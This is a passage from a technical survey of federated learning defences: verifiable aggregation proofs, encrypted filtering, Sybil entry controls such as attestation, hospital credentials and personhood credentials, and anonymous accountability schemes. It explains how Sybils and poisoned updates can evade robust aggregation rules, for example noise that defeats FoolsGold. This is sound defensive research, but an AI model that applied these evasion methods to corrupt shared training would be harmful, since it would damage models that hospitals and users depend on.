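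Armadillo is meant for small models, and its security settings cover updates of up to about 16,000 values. If proving time kept growing in proportion to model size, a client would need about 15 minutes per round for 1 million parameters and 2.5 hours for 10 million. An ordinary phone would probably need longer. Armadillo is therefore not yet practical for the larger models Daly and colleagues describe, which have 10 to 20 million parameters.

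### Letting outsiders check the server

Armadillo protects updates from a server that follows the protocol. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that may deviate from it, for example by leaving out a hospital's update or reporting a false average. Its design, intended for federations of institutions, lets the server read every update but requires it to prove that it applied a robust aggregation rule correctly.

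Each client scales its update to a length of 1. It then commits to every value in the scaled update and to the original length, and posts these commitments on a bulletin board whose entries nobody can change or delete, such as a blockchain. The client privately sends the server the information needed to open the commitments.

Under the robust rule, the server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction, measures each update's cosine similarity to it, and averages the updates whose similarity reaches a threshold. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this rule because proving it takes relatively little computation. Proving the median or Krum for a large model would take much more, because the median requires sorting and Krum requires comparing every pair of updates.

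Even the cosine similarity needs some adjustment, because divisions and square roots are expensive to prove. If $R$ is the reference, $u_i$ is client $i$'s scaled update and $\tau$ is the threshold, the test

$$\frac{R\cdot u_i}{\lVert R\rVert} \ge \tau$$

is equivalent, for a positive threshold, to

$$(R\cdot u_i)^2 \ge \tau^2\lVert R\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad R\cdot u_i \ge 0 .$$

The second condition is necessary because squaring would otherwise let through an update that points in the opposite direction.

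For each client, the server commits to a 1 if the update passes and a 0 if it fails, then multiplies the update by that hidden number. It proves that all these steps are correct without revealing any update. Anyone who can read the bulletin board, including clients and outside auditors, can check the proof. The checker also confirms that the proof covers every valid submission made before the deadline, so the server cannot omit one undetected.

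Only the server knows which clients it rejected, or how many. This makes it harder for an attacker to find out how much it can alter an update without being rejected, but it also prevents honest clients from finding out that they were rejected. A children's hospital could fail the test in every round and keep contributing for years without knowing that the model had learned nothing from its patients.

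The basic version assumes that the server does not collude with clients, because the server checks that each scaled update has a length of 1. If it accepted an oversized update from an accomplice, that update would have too much influence on the reference. Clients can remove the need for this assumption by proving the length themselves, but the proofs take longer to check. The protocol also relies on signatures to prevent a client from submitting twice in the same round.

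Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the time per round on a large cloud server:

| Parameters | Clients | Server creates the proof | Checking the proof | Checking clients' length proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 168 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 1,682 s |

For 100 hospitals and a million parameters, creating and checking the main proof takes about four minutes per round, or nearly three days over 1,000 rounds. That may be acceptable for a medical model that takes months to prepare. Storage could be a bigger problem, because at about 32 bytes per commitment, the hospitals would publish 3.2 GB every round.

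### A correct proof of a bad result

The rule performed well in tests on handwritten characters, artificial data and tweets, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. Six kinds of attack lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum, so using the simpler rule did not noticeably reduce protection. However, the tests included only untargeted attacks, so they did not measure protection against backdoors.

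The rule also assumes that no more than half of the clients are malicious. Suppose ten honest clients all send (1, 0), each Sybil sends (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.7. The reference direction depends on how many Sybils there are:

| Sybils | Honest clients' similarity | Sybils' similarity | Whom the server keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | Honest clients |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Everyone |
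| 15 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Sybils |

With 15 Sybils, the server excludes every honest client, and its proof is still valid. An auditor would correctly confirm that the server had followed the published rule.

A minority of Sybils may be able to exploit how the rule treats length. The server compares scaled updates but restores the accepted ones to their original lengths before averaging. The protocol limits these lengths only enough to keep the arithmetic from overflowing, so a Sybil whose update is close enough to the reference direction could declare a huge length and dominate the average. As with FLTrust, much of that update could still point at right angles to the reference. A range proof for the original length would prevent Sybils from declaring such huge lengths.

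### Filtering encrypted updates

Other researchers have tried to run robust rules without letting the server read the updates. Several earlier systems combine Krum, FLTrust or cosine similarity with secret sharing or with encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. Their main drawback is the overhead of comparing hidden values.

Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, reduces this cost with functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn the result of one calculation on encrypted data but not the data themselves. Each client encrypts its trained model and gives the server keys for comparing it with the current shared model. For each layer $l$, the server learns

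$$V_i^{(l)} = \frac{W_i^{(l)}\cdot W^{(l)}}{\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert},$$

where $W_i^{(l)}$ is the client's version of the layer and $W^{(l)}$ is the shared one. A model with four layers is thus reduced to four numbers. The server sorts clients into groups with similar numbers, discards the group whose members agree least with one another, and asks the clients for a key to the sum of the other models. The clients also add a secret constant to their models to hide the exact result from the server until the last round.

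In tests with 20 clients, SRFed protected the model better than six other methods when attackers labelled 0s as 4s. When half the clients were malicious and data differed greatly between clients, the model still recognised about 70% of the 0s, compared with almost none under the other methods. Training a small digit classifier took 28.7 hours with SRFed and 67.7 hours with ShieldFL, an earlier system that also compares encrypted updates.

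SRFed's filter treats differences between models in a group as a sign of attack, whereas FoolsGold treats very similar updates as a sign of Sybils. If Sybils all send the same model, SRFed's server may therefore keep them and discard a group of honest clients with varied data. Lu's tests do not cover this case, because the attackers either trained on mislabelled data or added random noise, which makes their models differ.

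The filter can also miss large changes because it measures each layer in only one direction. If the shared layer is (1, 0), an honest client's layer of (0.9, 0.1) and a Sybil's layer of (0.9, 5) both give a result of 0.9. The Sybil receives the shared model, so it can calculate which changes the server will not notice. SRFed does not require a range proof, which would limit the size of these changes.

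A range proof can be combined with a test of direction. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which each client proves limits on its hidden update's individual values, its length and its cosine similarity to a public reference. The encrypted update serves as the commitment, which saves a step, and the cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers. But the paper describes a test of the squared similarity, which on its own would also accept an update pointing in exactly the wrong direction, so clients would have to prove the sign as well.

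### Protected hardware and whom clients must trust

Protected hardware avoids most of this cryptography. Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents are meant to stay hidden even from the computer's owner. Clients check an attestation of which program is running there before they send their encrypted updates. The program decrypts the updates inside this area and can apply the median, Krum or any other rule. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR, a 2021 system that combines privacy with a robust rule this way.

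Clients then have to trust the manufacturer and the program. They also have to trust that the server's operator cannot extract secrets by observing the processor, for example through its timing or memory use. Each of the other designs requires a different kind of trust:

| Design | Who can read individual updates | What clients must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | No single server | At least one server does not collude with the others |
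| Armadillo | Nobody | The server follows the protocol, and enough decryptors are honest |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol | The server | The server keeps the updates confidential |
| SRFed | Nobody, but the server learns one number per layer | The server follows the protocol and does not collude with clients |
| Protected hardware | Only the program in the isolated area | The manufacturer, the program and the hardware's protection |

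A consortium that already lets one member see everyone's updates might choose Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol, because the consortium's main concern would be whether that member calculates the result correctly. Armadillo is a better fit if the updates must stay hidden from the server and the model is small. SRFed requires particular care about collusion, because all clients know the constant that hides the shared model and a single Sybil could give that constant to the server. A server that broke the rules could also request a "sum" that includes only one client's model.

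### What a valid proof leaves open

A range proof shows that a client knows an update within the limits, but not that the client trained on real data, or on any data at all. A Sybil can make up a vector of the maximum permitted length and truthfully prove that it is within the limit. A client that trains on swapped labels may also pass, because its update may be of normal size.

Like ordinary norm bounding, these limits stop attacks that depend on enlarging an update, but not subtler ones. Ma and colleagues cite RoFL's experiments, in which such limits blocked many severe attacks. They also cite a study in which a limit met by 90% of honest updates almost eliminated backdoors planted with enlarged updates.

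A proof also doesn't show that two clients are different people. Each Sybil can pass the same test, and the influence of many capped updates adds up. Armadillo ties every proof to one client and one round, so Sybils cannot share a proof or reuse an old one. But in the tests, creating a new proof took at most about 15 seconds on one processor core. A machine with 100 similar cores could produce proofs for 100 Sybils in the time an honest client needs for one. As with Douceur's puzzles, an attacker with more computing power can support proportionally more Sybils.

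## Controlling who may join

To keep out fake clients (Sybils), a server can require proof that a client runs on a genuine device, a credential from an issuer that vets participants, or evidence that each client belongs to a different person. These controls differ in how hard they make it to get an extra identity, whom everyone has to trust, and which honest participants they shut out.

### Checking the device

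Attestation lets a phone prove that it is real and runs the expected software. In a typical design, the manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected chip. The server sends the phone a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a description of the phone's software. An emulator doesn't have the key, so it cannot produce a valid signature.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system that trained models on tens of millions of phones. Google wanted the phones to take part anonymously, so it could not ask their owners to log in. Instead, it used Android's remote attestation to admit only genuine phones running the genuine app. The server typically picked a few hundred phones per round. It held their updates in memory until it had combined them, so that there was no log of individual updates for an intruder to steal.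 This also meant that the server could not use past updates to build a history of each phone.

Bonawitz and colleagues expected attestation to give some protection against compromised phones. They left open the problem of content farms, where people use unmodified phones to steer the model. These phones pass attestation because their hardware and software are genuine, and only the text typed into them is malicious. The attacker can poison the training data but cannot easily write an update directly or declare a false data size, because the genuine app computes both.

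If attestation limits each phone to one client, an extra identity costs about as much as a phone, or $25 by Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate. If an attacker can reinstall the app and return as a new client, one phone may provide many identities. The server could prevent this by recognising each phone's chip, but then the phones would no longer be fully anonymous. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys can't show that two users are different people, because one person can easily collect several.

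Attestation requires the server to trust the phone's manufacturer and the attestation service. It does not protect clients from a dishonest operator, who can buy genuine phones and fill a round with them. It also excludes honest people whose phones the service does not recognise, such as people who have replaced the operating system.

### Credentials for institutions

A hospital can show a licence, which gives an issuer something to check. Tertulino and colleagues use this in a system called TBFL, which works as follows:

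1. A hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a licensing board, a health ministry or the consortium's governing body.
2. The issuer checks the documents and signs a credential. It contains the hospital's digital address, the date of issue and an expiry date.
3. A registry, which is a program on a blockchain, checks the signature and adds the address to its list.
4. In each round, the hospital trains the model and sends the registry a hash of the result, a short code that would change if the model changed. The registry rejects hashes from addresses that are not on the list or whose credentials have expired or been revoked.
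5. The hospital sends the model itself to the server, which uses it only if it matches an accepted hash.

An attacker can create any number of addresses, but each needs the issuer's signature. To add an identity, the attacker must therefore deceive or bribe the issuer or steal its signing key. This has no market price, and how difficult it is depends on how careful the issuer is. If the issuer approves hospitals that do not exist, Sybils can join again.

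A licence also does not prove that a participant is independent of the others. A company that owns four licensed hospitals could obtain four valid credentials and hold four places in the federation. An issuer that wants to prevent this also has to check who owns each hospital.

Requiring credentials excludes institutions that the issuer does not recognise, which may include small clinics, research groups and foreign hospitals. But approved newcomers fare better than they do under reputation scores, because a new hospital's updates can have full weight from its first round.

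### Testing the gate on hospital records

Tertulino and colleagues compared this credential gate with other defences on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. They divided 546,028 adult admissions, 2.16% of which ended in death, among ten simulated hospitals. They trained a small neural network with 4,225 parameters to predict deaths from seven facts about each admission, such as the patient's age, insurance and number of diagnoses. In the attack experiments, training lasted 50 rounds, and 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined from round 10.

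They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the model tends to rank patients in the wrong order. Without an attack, 100 rounds of federated training reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.876 for training on the pooled data and 0.852 for hospitals that trained alone. An attack that lowers AUC by 0.02 can therefore cancel the benefit of training together.

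The simplest Sybils all sent the same random vector. Under plain averaging, the AUC fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. The median still reached 0.892 with five, but with ten it produced a model that gave every patient the same score. Norm clipping, which here shrank long updates to the median length, kept the AUC at 0.880 with ten Sybils but failed with 15. FoolsGold, which penalises clients with similar updates, stayed at 0.888 with 15.

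The Sybils defeated FoolsGold by adding different random noise to each update. The honest hospitals' updates then resembled one another more than the Sybils' updates did, so FoolsGold penalised the hospitals. With only five Sybils, their share of the total weight grew from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and AUC fell to 0.464.

The same amount of noise did not defeat every rule. With ten noisy Sybils, Krum reached 0.897 and the median 0.792. When the noise was a tenth as large, Krum and FoolsGold both reached 0.893, but the median fell to 0.500. An attacker who knows the server's rule can choose the amount of noise accordingly.

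The last group of Sybils behaved more like real hospitals. Each trained on 5,000 genuine records with the outcomes reversed, which assumes the attacker has access to real patient data. The researchers gave the robust rules the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule allowed.

| Defence | AUC with 5 Sybils (33%) | AUC with 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
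| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credential gate with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

With ten Sybils, the model trained with median aggregation had an AUC of 0.186, so about 81% of the time it ranked a survivor as more at risk than a patient who died. FoolsGold worked because the Sybils shared a goal and sent similar updates, and it never gave them more than 4% of the total weight.

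The gate kept AUC close to 0.874, its level without an attack. FoolsGold's slightly higher result does not mean that it removed Sybils better, because the server used plain averaging after the gate, and Tertulino and colleagues found that averaging became less accurate over many rounds even without an attack. When they combined the gate with the median, AUC was 0.893 whether 5, 10 or 15 Sybils sent identical random vectors.

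### When a credentialed hospital attacks

A credential shows who a hospital is, but not whether its updates are honest. The researchers tested this without Sybils by having the one or two largest hospitals reverse the outcomes in their own data.

| Defence | One malicious hospital | Two malicious hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Gate with plain averaging | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Gate with the median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

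Plain averaging gave these hospitals the most weight because they had the most data. The results also varied widely between the three runs, which each divided the records differently. With two malicious hospitals, the AUCs were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204, so the average of 0.411 is not close to the result of any run.

The median withstood the attack because the two malicious hospitals were a minority of the ten. The gate limits the number of identities, while the median limits what a few admitted attackers can do. Tertulino and colleagues recommend using the gate with a robust rule unless every member is trustworthy. They did not test insiders who plant backdoors, work together on a more refined attack or lie about how much data they have.

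The median may also harm hospitals with few deaths in a way that these figures do not show. These hospitals gained most from federated training when there was no attack. In one run, three hospitals with death rates below 1% improved their AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 compared with training alone. If the median excluded their unusual updates, they could lose this benefit while the overall AUC barely changed.

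### What the hospital study tests

The gate's success against Sybils follows from its design. Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from an uncredentialed sender can affect the model if four conditions hold:

- The issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe.
- Nobody can forge signatures or find two models with the same hash.
- The blockchain records valid transactions correctly.
- The server combines exactly the updates that the registry accepted.

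Under these conditions, the server never uses a Sybil's update, so its content is irrelevant. The gate used a correct list of legitimate hospitals supplied by the researchers, while the median used only the updates. The gap between 0.873 for the gate and 0.186 for the median therefore does not show that the gate is better at recognising malicious updates.

The experiment mainly tests whether the software enforces the design and how well the gate works with a robust rule. The registry accepted none of the 15,785 hashes that Sybils tried to submit during training. In separate tests, it also rejected forged, expired and revoked credentials. It failed to record 3 of the 31,500 hashes from legitimate hospitals, probably because of temporary faults in the test computer's blockchain software.

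The training runs used a simpler version of the registry, in which the issuer itself adds each hospital to the list. The researchers tested signed credentials separately, without training a model. They did not simulate mistakes by the issuer, which are probably the most important risk in practice.

Their other results are also limited. All the records came from one hospital system, so the simulated hospitals did not differ in how they record diagnoses or treat patients. The model was very small. Each result averages only three to five runs, which is enough to show that the median collapsed but not to rank defences whose AUCs differ by 0.01.

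### What the gate costs

Checking credentials takes little time. On a local test blockchain, submitting a hash took about 50 milliseconds, while a hospital took 5 seconds to train in each round. Confirmation took about 1.2 seconds on a public test version of Arbitrum, a network that bundles transactions to reduce fees, and 10.6 seconds on a test version of Ethereum.

The fees depend on the blockchain. At the prices that Tertulino and colleagues assumed, ten hospitals would pay the following amounts in total:

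| Network | One round | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $28 | $2,812 |
| Arbitrum | $0.14 | $14 |

The Arbitrum figures leave out a charge for posting data to Ethereum. Ethereum's own fees vary widely, and a round would cost $1.41 at a twentieth of the assumed transaction price. Because the blockchain stores only the model's hash, a larger model would not cost more.

A consortium may not need a blockchain. The issuer could sign ordinary digital certificates, and the server could check them whenever a hospital connects. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this would exclude Sybils equally well with almost no overhead. The blockchain's advantage is that every member can see which hospitals the issuer approved and which updates the registry accepted. Checking whether the server averaged those updates correctly would still require a proof like the one Lesaignoux and colleagues designed.

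### One credential per person

A service that runs federated learning on users' phones could ask for proof that each client belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which could provide this proof. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder can use it to prove that they are a person without revealing who they are. The credentials are meant for online services such as social media, but a federated learning server could use them to admit one client per person.

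To get a credential, a person must do something software cannot do alone, such as appear in person or present a document that required an in-person check to obtain. The issuer could be a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, or an organisation that scans people's eyes. Credentials expire or require regular checks, which makes stolen or sold ones less useful.

Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that no single institution controls who can take part online. If a server accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could run five clients, so an attacker would need only a fifth as many people. The server could accept fewer issuers, but this would exclude more people.

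Even a widely available credential would exclude some people. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, so they could not get a credential that requires one. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who do not exist. The proposal recommends independent audits to make this easier to discover.

World ID, for example, aims to give each person one identity. Its Orb, a spherical camera, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not registered before. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World ID became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026, and that the company offers to place Orbs in their offices. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people still have to visit an Orb to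 prove they are unique, so the system excludes anyone who cannot reach one.

Users of such a system must also trust how it handles their biometric data. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World ID design for checking returning users. The design sends their raw biometric data to a closed face-matching program in an isolated part of a cloud computer. World ID has a separate face check that runs on the user's phone.

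Governments could avoid new biometric scans by building on digital identity cards. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes such a system but acknowledges that it would exclude people without a suitable state ID or a personal device. The state could also stop someone from getting new access tokens by revoking their ID.

### Renting real people

A few people can control many accounts even when a system verifies that each account belongs to a different person. This happened on Idena, a blockchain that tried to give each person one account and one vote. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers Idena's first three years. Nikulin is a founder of Idena.

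Idena tested all participants at the same time, as Douceur's argument requires. Every one to three weeks, each participant had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that computers could not solve at the time. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that even an exceptional person could pass the test for only two or three accounts. To discourage people from selling their accounts, Idena locked up a fifth of their earnings. After a sale, the seller could still withdraw this money, which would cancel the account and leave the buyer with nothing.

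These measures largely kept out bots and discouraged sales, but operators found people who would solve the puzzles and hand over control of their accounts. Each time, an account earned $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work, and some operators shared this money with the people who passed the tests. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of all accounts, and the largest three controlled about 19%.

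In federated learning, 19% of clients could be enough to defeat a robust aggregation rule if honest clients' data differ greatly. Renting identities might also be harder to notice than on Idena, where transactions are public. A person could install an app, prove that they are unique and let the attacker supply the training data.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the general point that such systems limit identities only if people cannot resell, share or automate their credentials. *Clear Human Web* cites an online marketplace where AI agents hire people, at a median price of $25, for tasks that include credential fraud and evading identity checks. That price is for a task and may not buy a lasting identity, but it suggests that willing people may not be hard to find.

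### Objections to personhood credentials

Other critics worry more about what happens if the credentials work. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thinks the 2024 proposal would probably succeed technically and almost certainly lead to abuse. Once people routinely prove they are human, services could also ask them to prove they are adults, citizens or members of a political party.

Ford (2020) argues in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that identity checks, biometrics and networks of people who vouch for one another all leave users open to exclusion, identity theft and coercion. Coercion is a particular problem for a server that relies on these methods, because a person acting under threat would pass the same checks as a willing participant.

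Adler and colleagues warn of many of these risks, including that hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents and that people may speak less freely if they believe someone can identify them. A keyboard app could reduce the harm by requiring a credential to help train the model but not to use the keyboard, although the model would then learn nothing from people without one.

### The price of an extra identity

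The table applies these prices to the earlier example of an app with 10,000 honest users, where an attacker needs about 1,100 extra clients to fill a tenth of the places. The figures for personhood credentials assume that people would rent out their identities for what an Idena account earned, and that each person provides one client.

| Entry control | What an extra client requires | Cost of 1,100 |
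|---|---|---|
| None | An emulator or a hijacked device, $1 or less | $1,100 or less |
| Attestation | A genuine phone, $25 | About $28,000 |
| Personhood credential | A willing person, $2 to $14 per check | $2,200 to $15,400 per check |

Hiring people may therefore be cheaper than buying phones for a short attack. Over a longer period, phones could be cheaper because the attacker pays for them only once, while hired people have to pass the check again. Requiring both controls might add little to the attacker's cost, because many of the people hired already own a phone.

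For a service with a billion users, the attacker would need 111 million extra clients. Hiring that many people would cost at least $222 million per check, and keeping the operation secret would be almost impossible. A narrow attack remains more realistic. The rare-phrase attack described earlier would cost $500,000 in phones but only $40,000 to $280,000 per check in rented identities.

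## Holding participants accountable without naming them

A consortium can revoke the credential of a named hospital that sends bad updates. When clients are anonymous, the server may be unable to link two bad updates from the same client. Several cryptographic tools give the server some of this control while keeping honest clients anonymous.

### Four separate powers

"Accountability" can refer to any of four powers over a client:

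- limiting it to one update per round
- linking its updates from different rounds
- excluding it from later rounds
- revealing its name

A server that knows its clients' names can detect when one client sends two updates in a round, link a client's updates across rounds, exclude banned clients, and identify who sent an update. Each of these abilities can exist without the others. A server can notice that two updates in one round came from the same client without recognising that client in the next round. A lasting pseudonym lets it link updates across rounds without learning a name. It can exclude banned clients by making everyone prove that they are not on a ban list, without finding out who is on it. An outside authority can hold a key that reveals the sender of a single update, even if the server cannot link any updates.

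However, anyone who can name the sender of every update can also link each sender's updates, count them and exclude the sender. Designs that aim to separate these powers therefore give them to different parties.

### Group signatures

A group signature proves that some member of a group signed a message, without showing which one. In a typical scheme, it works as follows:

1. An issuer checks each applicant and gives it a credential.
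2. To send an update, the client encrypts its own identifier with the public key of an opening authority.
3. It signs the update and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential and that the encrypted identifier belongs to that credential.
4. The server checks the signature with one public key for the whole group.
5. If there is a reason to identify the sender, the authority decrypts the identifier.

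With a group signature, the server learns only that a member sent the update, while the issuer knows who joined. The opening authority can identify the sender of any update it sees, including an honest one, so clients have to trust it not to misuse its key. Splitting the key among several parties reduces this risk. A basic group signature also does not limit how many updates a member can send, because the server cannot tell whether a hundred valid signatures came from one member or a hundred.

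A ring signature hides the signer among a list of public keys, so it needs no central authority. *FedPoP* (2025), a proposal for proving that a client took part in training, warns that such a list can help a curious server identify clients and link their participation. With no issuer to prevent it, an adversary can also add keys for its own fake clients (Sybils).

### One update per round

Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest, but do not build, a different kind of group signature for their verifiable protocol. Ordinary signatures would show which hospitals took part in each round. The suggested kind has no opening authority, so nobody can reveal the signer, but anyone can tell when a member signs twice in the same round. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) includes such signatures in a design for training object detectors for traffic systems, where roadside computers use them to enforce one update per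 client per round.

One way to link messages only within a round is to give each client a secret number $u$ and each round a public base $b_t$, computed from the round's details. The client sends the pseudonym

$$N_t = b_t^{\,u}$$

and proves that $u$ is the secret number in its credential. Suppose $u=3$ and all results are remainders after division by 23. If the first round's base is 3, the pseudonym is $3^3 = 27$, which leaves 4. If the next round's base is 6, it is $6^3=216$, which leaves 9. A client that submits twice in the first round sends 4 both times, so the server notices. To link the 4 to the 9, the server would have to discover that both have the same exponent. That is easy with numbers this small but infeasible in the groups that real systems use.

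The limit applies to credentials, so an adversary with ten credentials gets ten pseudonyms and can send ten updates per round.

*AnoFel* (2023) also hides which registered client sent an update. It keeps a public list of commitments, one per registered client, and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a sender is registered. Clients can join at any time and skip rounds without disrupting the others.

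### Tokens in limited numbers

Services with millions of phones can instead give each phone a limited number of anonymous tokens. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, designed at Apple. An attester checks that the phone is genuine and has not asked for too many tokens. A separate issuer signs tokens for a particular use without learning which phone asked for them.

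The issuer creates a blind signature by signing a token without seeing it. In a small example using RSA, a common signature method, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3.

1. The phone picks the token 5 and the blinding number 2. It sends $5\times 2^3=40$, which leaves 7.
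2. The issuer computes $7^7$, which leaves 28, and returns it.
3. The phone divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14.
4. The server computes $14^3=2744$, which leaves 5, so 14 is a valid signature on the token.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognise the 5 and 14 that the server later receives. The server keeps a list of used tokens and rejects repeats.

Timing could still identify a phone that requested a token just before using it. Talwar and colleagues therefore have phones request tokens at random times and store them. This protects anonymity even if the attester or the issuer colludes with one of the two servers that add up the updates. If the attester and the issuer colluded with each other, they could learn which phones had requested tokens for a given task, but blinding would still hide which token each phone received.

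The tokens also make it harder for a dishonest server to surround one real phone with Sybils, because each Sybil needs a token from a genuine device. The servers can also reject a batch if contributions arrive at more than twice the expected rate. If honest phones contribute at their usual rate, Sybils can make up at most half of an accepted batch. This limit protects privacy more than it protects the model, because Sybils sending half the updates can still do a lot of damage.

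A phone that takes part often would need many tokens. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a single credential that a client can use a fixed number of times. Suppose the limit is three uses per training task. The client numbers its uses 0, 1 and 2, and each time proves that the number is below three without revealing it. It also sends a tag that depends on its secret, the task and the hidden number. A fourth use would have to repeat a number, so its tag would match an earlier one. The server could then reject it and link the two messages to the same client, but could not identify that client.

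The internet standards group developing this credential abandoned it in July 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not find an attractive version whose uses would stay unlinkable to someone with a quantum computer. A server could record messages now and use such a computer to link them years later. Round pseudonyms of the form $b_t^{\,u}$ have the same weakness.

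### Linking faults before revealing a name

A consortium may want to let one mistake pass but identify a member that keeps breaking the rules. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) is designed for this. As in Prio, each client splits its update between two servers, which jointly check that the update's length is within a limit.

The client also sends a round pseudonym and an encryption of its handle $g^u$, where $g$ is a public number and $u$ is the client's secret. The handle stays the same in every round, but only a tracing committee can decrypt it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the pseudonym, the handle and the credential all use the same $u$.

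The protocol recognises two faults. Either the client submits more than once in a round, or both servers find that its update is too long. It then proceeds in stages:

1. The servers sign a record of the fault, and a public log checks and stores it.
2. The tracing committee decrypts the handle, and the log counts the faults under it.
3. Once a handle has $q$ faults, a separate identification committee uses its own secret $\kappa$ to compute $(g^u)^\kappa$.
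4. The issuer looks up this value in its directory and finds the client's name.

The directory contains the right value because each client computed it at registration. The identification committee publishes $K=g^\kappa$, and the client gives the issuer $K^u$, which equals $(g^u)^\kappa$. In the example with remainders after division by 23, suppose $g=2$, $u=3$ and $\kappa=7$. Then $K$ is 13, and the issuer stores $13^3$, which reduces to 12. The client's handle is $2^3=8$. If the client commits enough faults, the committee computes $8^7$, which also reduces to 12.

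Mishra and colleagues assume that the servers do not collude, that the issuer and the log follow the protocol, and that each committee has too few corrupt members to use its key. The table shows what different groups could learn if these assumptions failed. In it, "committee" means enough of its members to use the key.

| Who colludes | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Issuer and one server | Who registered, but not who sent which update |
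| Both servers | The content of every update |
| Tracing committee and one server | Which updates came from the same client |
| Tracing committee, one server and the issuer | The same, but still no names |
| Identification committee and issuer | The name behind a handle after one fault instead of $q$ |
| Both committees, one server and the issuer | The sender of every update |

The two servers could also frame an honest client. Although anyone can check a duplicate submission, the test of a hidden update's length can't be repeated from the log, so people have to rely on the servers' signatures. As with all these tools, a client's internet address may reveal its identity unless it connects through a network such as Tor.

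The added overhead is small. A client needs about 2 milliseconds and 1.2 kilobytes per submission. A server needs 1.9 milliseconds per submission when it checks them in batches of 1,000, or about nine seconds of computing for 5,000 phones. Each committee's calculation takes less than 4.3 milliseconds. These figures exclude the length check itself, the network and the training.

VeilFL does not try to prevent Sybil registration or credential sharing. Under a limit of three faults, an adversary with 1,000 registered Sybils could commit 2,000 faults, two per Sybil, before any identity was revealed.

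### Banning a client without identifying it

A server may want to keep a client out without ever learning who it is. Lu, Cui and Lu (2026), in *WhiteCloak*, describe a way to do this with secure aggregation. Every client has a registered identifier $i$, which it hides from the server. In each round, it picks a random number $\xi$ and computes a one-time credential

$$c = F_i(\xi),$$

where $F$ is a function whose results look random to anyone who does not know $i$. If the client breaks a rule, the server adds the pair $(c,\xi)$ to a ban list. In the next round, every client has to prove that its own identifier does not produce $c$ from $\xi$. The banned client cannot do this, even though it has a new credential.

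The server can keep several lists so that only the $q$-th fault leads to a ban. Bans can also expire. To count faults, the server has to learn how many times the client has broken the rules before, which reveals a little about the client's history, particularly if few clients have earlier faults.

The issuer must not share the registered identifiers with the server. If the issuer kept a list of them, it and the server could compute $F_i(\xi)$ for every identifier, see which result matched a client's credential, and so name the sender of every update. VeilFL avoids this because its issuer never learns the secret $u$.

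WhiteCloak's ban list alone also does not limit a client to one update per round. The client chooses $\xi$, so it could create two credentials that look unrelated. A round pseudonym would solve this.

Lu and colleagues measured the system's overhead with 500 clients, 25 of them banned. For a language model trained on Shakespeare, the system added 1.8 seconds and 36 kilobytes per client to a round that already took 520 seconds. For a small digit classifier, it added 1.4 seconds to a 6.7-second round. The overhead grows with the number of newly banned clients, although clients can reuse their proofs for older bans.

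### Finding a rule-breaker behind a sum

When the server has access only to the sum of the clients' updates, it cannot identify which client corrupted that sum. ACORN (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), on which WhiteCloak builds, uses range proofs to solve this problem for oversized updates.

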